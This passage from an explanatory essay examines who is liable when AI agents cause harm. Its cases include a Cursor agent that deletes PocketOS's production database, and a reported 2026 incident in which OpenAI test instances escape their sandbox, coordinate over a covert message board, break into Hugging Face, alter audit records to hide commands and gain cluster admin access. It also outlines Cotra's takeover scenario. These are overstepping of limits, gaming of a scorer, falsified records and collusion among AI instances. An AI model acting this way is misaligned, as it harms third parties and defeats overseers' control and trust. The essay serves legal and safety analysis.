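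The best-known official statement of the tool position comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, he answered a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, quotes him promising to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" while he is chairman. He rejected the idea that AI tools "have wills and desires of their own". Comparing them to a hammer, he said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

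Ferguson also said that in many cases where companies had announced that a system broke loose, the audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. An audit trail records what a system did and on whose instructions. Ferguson compared these cases to a joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does.

Even if the claim were true of every audit trail, it would leave out what worries safety researchers, which is that an agent may choose a harmful method by itself. The furniture shop's records would show that the clerk told the assistant to clear the inbox and that it did, but they would contain no order to send bank details to a stranger. "It did what it was told" would therefore be wrong about the step that caused the harm. Someone trying to predict the next incident needs to know if the agent chose that step itself.

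Ferguson can hold companies responsible without the claim, because an employer has to pay for harm a driver causes, also when the driver ignored instructions. By tying responsibility to instructions, he even gives companies a possible defence when records show that the system didn't follow them.

The hammer comparison also implies that only one person is using the tool. Hennis, who runs training courses on AI rules, writes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) that Reuters took the remarks to be about developers who instruct agents. Hennis points out that when a company uses an AI agent, its own staff often give the instructions.

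Ferguson's earlier record supports a narrow reading. In September 2024, when he was an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he thought the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do.

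The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that it did so because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know what its users would do.

The two positions are consistent. Someone who sells a hammer is usually not liable for harm done with it, but the person who swings it is. This distinction protects Rytr, but not a developer whose own staff were running the agent. It doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer gives a harmless instruction and the product does something harmful, which is probably the most common case for an ordinary business.

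Ferguson's remarks are not law either. Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports them and that any real case would depend on its facts. The remarks do indicate how the agency may approach the next incident.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 shows what Ferguson's account leaves out. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, described how Cursor, a programming assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and its backups. It did so in about nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

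According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem itself, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

Brinsa uses the case to distinguish what an agent has been told from what it is able to do. The platform's design is a third factor.

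| Layer | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent broke its written safety rules | Anthropic and Cursor, by making it follow rules more reliably |
| Permission | A token within the agent's reach could delete live customer data | PocketOS, by keeping the token elsewhere or using one with fewer powers |
| Platform design | Nobody had to confirm the deletion, and the backups disappeared too | Railway, by requiring a second step and separating the backups |

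A change at any of these layers would probably have prevented the disaster or made it much less serious. The agent disobeyed its instructions, so Ferguson's description doesn't fit. But Brinsa is right that the software did not give itself the power it used, because it never exceeded the access it was given.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had violated. A language model can write a convincing explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true, so the list is better evidence that the agent had been given the rules than of why it broke them. Many headlines nonetheless presented the list as a confession.

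Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that he thought advertised safety faster than it delivered it. He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, since his own company had left the token where the agent could find it. A court would not have to choose one culprit, because many American courts divide fault by percentage. If PocketOS had lost $100,000 and was 30% at fault, it could collect up to $70,000 from the others, unless its contracts limited their liability. Railway eventually recovered the data.

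### The nearest person to blame

Dividing fault fairly requires someone to investigate every layer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often stop at the worker closest to the machine. She called such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The worker takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

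One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. They then reduced the emergency water supply, which made things worse. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had made the mistake very easy to make.

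The fatal Uber crash of 2018 had a similar result. The car's automatic emergency braking was off, and Uber relied on a safety driver to take over if anything went wrong. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

The driver was partly to blame, as investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention. Elish's idea gives a reason to be suspicious when someone's share of the blame is much larger than their share of the control, but it doesn't excuse everyone who works with automation.

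The furniture shop's clerk could end up in the same position. If the shopkeeper requires her to approve 400 replies in an eight-hour day, she will have at most 72 seconds for each, but she will still be on record as having approved the leak. Adding a human approval step can therefore make it easier to find someone to blame without making a leak much less likely.

### AI agents that hire people

Criminal law is harder to adapt because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook examines AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. One site, RentAHuman, already exists for this purpose, and in one listing an AI agent offered to pay someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona.

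Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to win back customers from a rival, and the agent pays a courier to collect a package from the rival's office. The package contains a stolen customer list, but the courier thinks it is an ordinary delivery. When a person arranges a crime this way, courts treat the courier as an "innocent agent" and convict the arranger. Here the arranger is software, which in law has no mind, and the owner never intended a theft, so it may be that no one had the guilty mind that the crime requires.

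Krook also considers an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish, and a user who orders a team of AI agents to commit a crime. In the second case the user clearly has a guilty mind, so the difficulty is mainly finding evidence. Investigators would have to trace the order through several agents and the people those agents hired, none of whom might know the whole plan.

AI systems can also encourage a crime that someone else is planning. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he intended to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later caught him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. Krook argues that a human who said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory. In an earlier English case, judges suggested that replying "oh goody" to a man who said he was going to kill his wife could make someone an accessory. The judge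 in Chail's case found that the chatbot's encouragement had played a part, but did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker was culpable.

Hacking laws have the same difficulty. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised it at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. The main American hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer. A company may not meet that condition if its AI agent breaks into a system that nobody at the company had heard of.

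Krook proposes to fill these gaps by making users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and by creating offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public. He finds punishing the AI systems themselves impractical.

Strict liability seems too harsh for the workers. Someone who delivers a sealed package can rarely find out what it is for, and a criminal conviction is much more serious than having to pay compensation. Recklessness, which Krook also discusses, is a better standard. A user who gives an AI agent a credit card and ignores clear signs that it is breaking the law has done something wrong, even without intending a particular crime. For users who could not have known, compensation through a civil court may be enough.

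### European duties and intended use

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates systems before they do harm. It gives different duties to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on whether it is intended for use as a safety component in a product such as a machine, or in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

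This suits software that does one job, but AI agents often have a general task and choose the steps themselves. The furniture shop's assistant is for handling e-mail, which is not on the list. But if job applications arrive in the inbox, it might start rejecting candidates, and recruitment is on the list. Under the Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but in this case nobody decided to change anything.

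Gardhouse and colleagues use an office vending machine to illustrate how little an AI system's intended use can reveal about its behaviour. Anthropic asked Claude to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses were trivial, but nobody could have predicted this behaviour from the description "runs a vending machine".

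They also describe a problem of "many hands". The model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the business that uses it each know different things, and the Act relies on them to pass information along. Separate rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model is for, so the largest developers still have some duties. But in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

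A different law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to Hennis, the directive counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer.

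The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose lost data belonged to a business. It would probably not help the furniture shop's customer either, because her bank details were disclosed rather than lost. She would probably have to rely on data protection law.

### American investigations and lawsuits

The United States has no comparable general law on AI, so regulators and plaintiffs rely on older laws. Five days after Ferguson spoke in Austin, a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI may pose to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that the investigation covers METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The investigation reportedly concerns companies' controls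 on AI agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of their test environments.

Cerrudo (2026) reported in *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* that by mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These demands are part of an investigation and do not establish that anyone broke the law.

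Consumer protection law has the advantage of mostly avoiding the question of what an AI system intended. The FTC can look at what a company told its customers and whether its practices were unfair to them. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it can also enforce the safety commitments leading developers made at the White House in September. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it brought the Rytr case, has called on regulators to use existing laws against companies that release dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). She and Ferguson disagreed about Rytr, but they agree that regulators don't need to wait for a new law.

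Private lawsuits have tested whether a chatbot counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

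## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion described at each level

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, the model has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances, which were meant to work separately and without internet access. Some of them got around the controls, left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

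Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before knowing who was behind it, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

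Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, one from OpenAI and the other from three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 instances had discovered an unauthorised way to communicate, which the researchers call a message board. The instances exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

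### The single instances

Each instance had instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that any other method would fail. But ExploitGym's makers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that instances discussed on the message board.

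The instances soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

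Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 instances wrote down when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An instance could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
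| Shared access or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another instance | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other instances | 21 |

Many instances recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers saw no instance conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the test in the transcripts they checked for this. A few refused to take part, and one that took part avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. But of the 533 instances that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

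Only three to six instances considered alerting a person, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task.

### The group

The main message board began when an instance with an impossible task asked for ideas. About ten hours later, another instance with the same task and a larger computing budget introduced itself, and the first instance shared its notes. The new instance became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen instances, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other instances coordinated the attack on Hugging Face itself, with instances specialising in different parts of the work.

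The group also developed rules, such as posting HOLD to make others wait and VETO to stop a plan. One instance proposed e-mailing the owner of a dataset using hijacked access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first complied.

Some instances risked failing their own tasks to help the others. In one kind of experiment, an instance arranged for information about the scorer to reach the message board after it had submitted its answer and shut down, when it could no longer benefit. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, or that had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would reject them for it. One instance agreed to a different risky experiment, then hesitated because it didn't want to waste its remaining budget. It decided to go ahead after another instance argued that the result would "save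 hundreds", but the researchers could not confirm that it did. The instance that invented the first kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task was too high.

This makes it hard to say how many agents there were. If we count agents by shared goals, instances that give up their own chances for the group look like parts of one agent. But they also traded favours, ignored one another's requests to pause and weighed their own scores. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the cooperation was what most worried Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, because AI systems may coordinate better and much faster than people. However, the coordination was often poor. One instance gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and carried it out.

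### OpenAI

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. It had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

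The company had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an instance using an earlier message board, and others reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to instances using a message board but decided not to stop the evaluation.
- On 4 July, the instances' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

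A new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the earlier board or understand its significance. As in the press accounts of Minab, the organisation had information that did not reach the people making the decision.

OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an instance that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI also trains some models to work in teams, and believes that the unauthorised communication developed from this training. An account that starts with the company can therefore explain where the instances' behaviour came from as well as why nobody stopped them.

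### People as users

Researchers chose the test and started it, but nobody asked for the attack. OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It was not misuse, because no person intended the harm. In the spying campaign of 2025, by contrast, people picked the victims and approved the break-ins.

Treating a person and an AI system as a pair also makes little sense here, because no one was reading the instances' work and approving each step, as the furniture shop's clerk was supposed to do. The staff who answered the June alert came closest, but they were deciding whether to stop an evaluation, not whether to attack a company.

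### What the tests of agency show

The intentional stance explains this case well. If we assume that the instances wanted to pass and believed that the scorer would check their methods, their strangest behaviour makes sense. They kept working for days after they had the answers, and some warned newcomers not to look at the flag, whereas a system that was simply seeking the flag would have looked at it. These assumptions also give a much shorter description than a list of 70,000 messages and files. They explain the self-sacrifice less well unless we add a desire to help the group, which lengthens the description.

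Explaining the attack this way afterwards is easier than predicting it. Still, someone who knew about the events of May and June could reasonably have expected instances with impossible tasks to look for each other again.

The causal test would require an experiment. OpenAI could truthfully tell some instances that the scorer checks only the flag. If the instances had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, they should then submit the flag and stop. OpenAI could tell other instances that it would discard every score. An instance that cared only about its score would then have no reason to attack anyone.

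OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This finding is valuable for prevention, but it doesn't show which consequences the instances were pursuing, because the comparison didn't vary what an attack would achieve.

Under a strict test of intention, one could still deny that the instances did anything on purpose. They wrote reasons that matched their actions, but on Davidson's account those reasons also have to cause the actions in the right way. Keshet would add that "sacrifice" and "unethical" meant something only to the people who later read the transcripts. The instances are harder to rule out on Fenoglio's account, because they held one another to commitments, and one told another to "please honor commit". Fenoglio could reply that this gave them no standing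 among people, who cannot hold an instance to account after it has shut down. These objections matter for blame, but the attack would have been just as predictable if they were right.

### Whether the instances did what they were told

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, claimed that audit trails in many such cases show AI systems following instructions. The Hugging Face case fits that description only partly, but it cannot refute his claim on its own because he was answering a question about a different incident.

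People told the models to hack something, reduced their safeguards and trained them to pursue high scores. Some instances joined the attack on orders from other instances. One instance objected to doing unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though someone with authority had approved it.

The attack went beyond what people told the system to do. The instructions limited each instance to one weakness in one program, and many instances wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Zweifel-Keegan quotes Ferguson as saying that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what someone tells it to do, but that doesn't describe this attack. Bolt argues that later reporting made the incident look more like a failure by the people responsible for monitoring and stopping the models. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible,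 but it doesn't mean that anyone ordered the attack.

Audit trails may also become less reliable. The instances developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. These alterations were all small, obvious tests, but larger ones might have been harder to detect.

### Cotra's warning and the simpler explanation

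Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal assessment in a separate post, which Platformer quotes. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far AI systems had come, not the probability of a takeover.

In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. They recruit newer and more capable models and compromise the systems meant to detect them. The company hands more of its work to these models until they control the company and the development of their successors. If governments and armies depend on the same models by then, the agents could seize power over those institutions too. At the end of August, Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by about the end of February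 2027.

Some later events resemble the beginning of this scenario. Between 13 and 19 July, instances gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for part of the company's security monitoring, according to Sabin. In a separate test, another internal model found access material that earlier instances had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment, though he doubted there had been one.

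The simpler explanation is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On this view, messages, stolen access and false records were all ways to get a passing score. The instances mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer, rarely wrote about hiding from people, and left their written reasoning unaltered.

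This explains most of what the investigators found, but it isn't very reassuring, because the classic argument for misalignment requires only that a system find power useful for its goal, not that it want power for its own sake. The simpler explanation also doesn't easily explain why some instances risked their own scores to help others. Some of them thought they had almost no chance of passing anyway, so they had little to lose. But others had large budgets left, and Wijk and colleagues often saw instances help one another with no clear benefit to their own tasks. A habit learned in team training could explain this without any plan to take over, though it would still be a goal that OpenAI did not want them to pursue in this test.

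Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how hard the remaining steps are. A rogue deployment would have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, from people who were looking for it, but these instances crashed a service and set off alerts. Cotra could answer that the instances were not trying to hide from people, so the crash and alerts are weak evidence of how well similar systems could hide if they tried.

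### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Cotra's scenario needs agents with an aim that outlasts the test. The simpler explanation does not, so the two predict different things.

| Evidence | If the instances only want to pass | If they have an aim beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| Instances that can report a task as impossible without losing points | They report it and stop | Some keep gathering access |
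| Instances that know their score won't count | They have no reason to attack | Some attack anyway |
| Records from after 13 July | They used their new access to pass tests | They tried to keep copies running after the tests |
| Monitoring by people that cannot affect the score | They don't try to avoid it | Some hide from it |

A model might guess that such an experiment was a test and behave better than usual, so researchers would also need evidence from its training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind them.

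Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that the tendency to cheat is not limited to OpenAI's models. According to Platformer, Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model in one of its cybersecurity studies tried to cheat at least some of the time. This supports the simpler explanation, because developers everywhere reward models for completing tasks. But it doesn't explain why so many instances helped each other.

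### Limits of the investigation

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, before the instances took over part of OpenAI's own research cluster. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. They could not try the experiments above on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

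Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that these contain a bit over 90% of the instances' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Since nobody could read that much in six days, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and pick out examples. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the instance it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The overall numbers and the quoted messages are therefore firmer evidence than the classification of motives.

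OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected to these terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have. But OpenAI did not have to disclose the incident. According to Booth, the new safety laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion.
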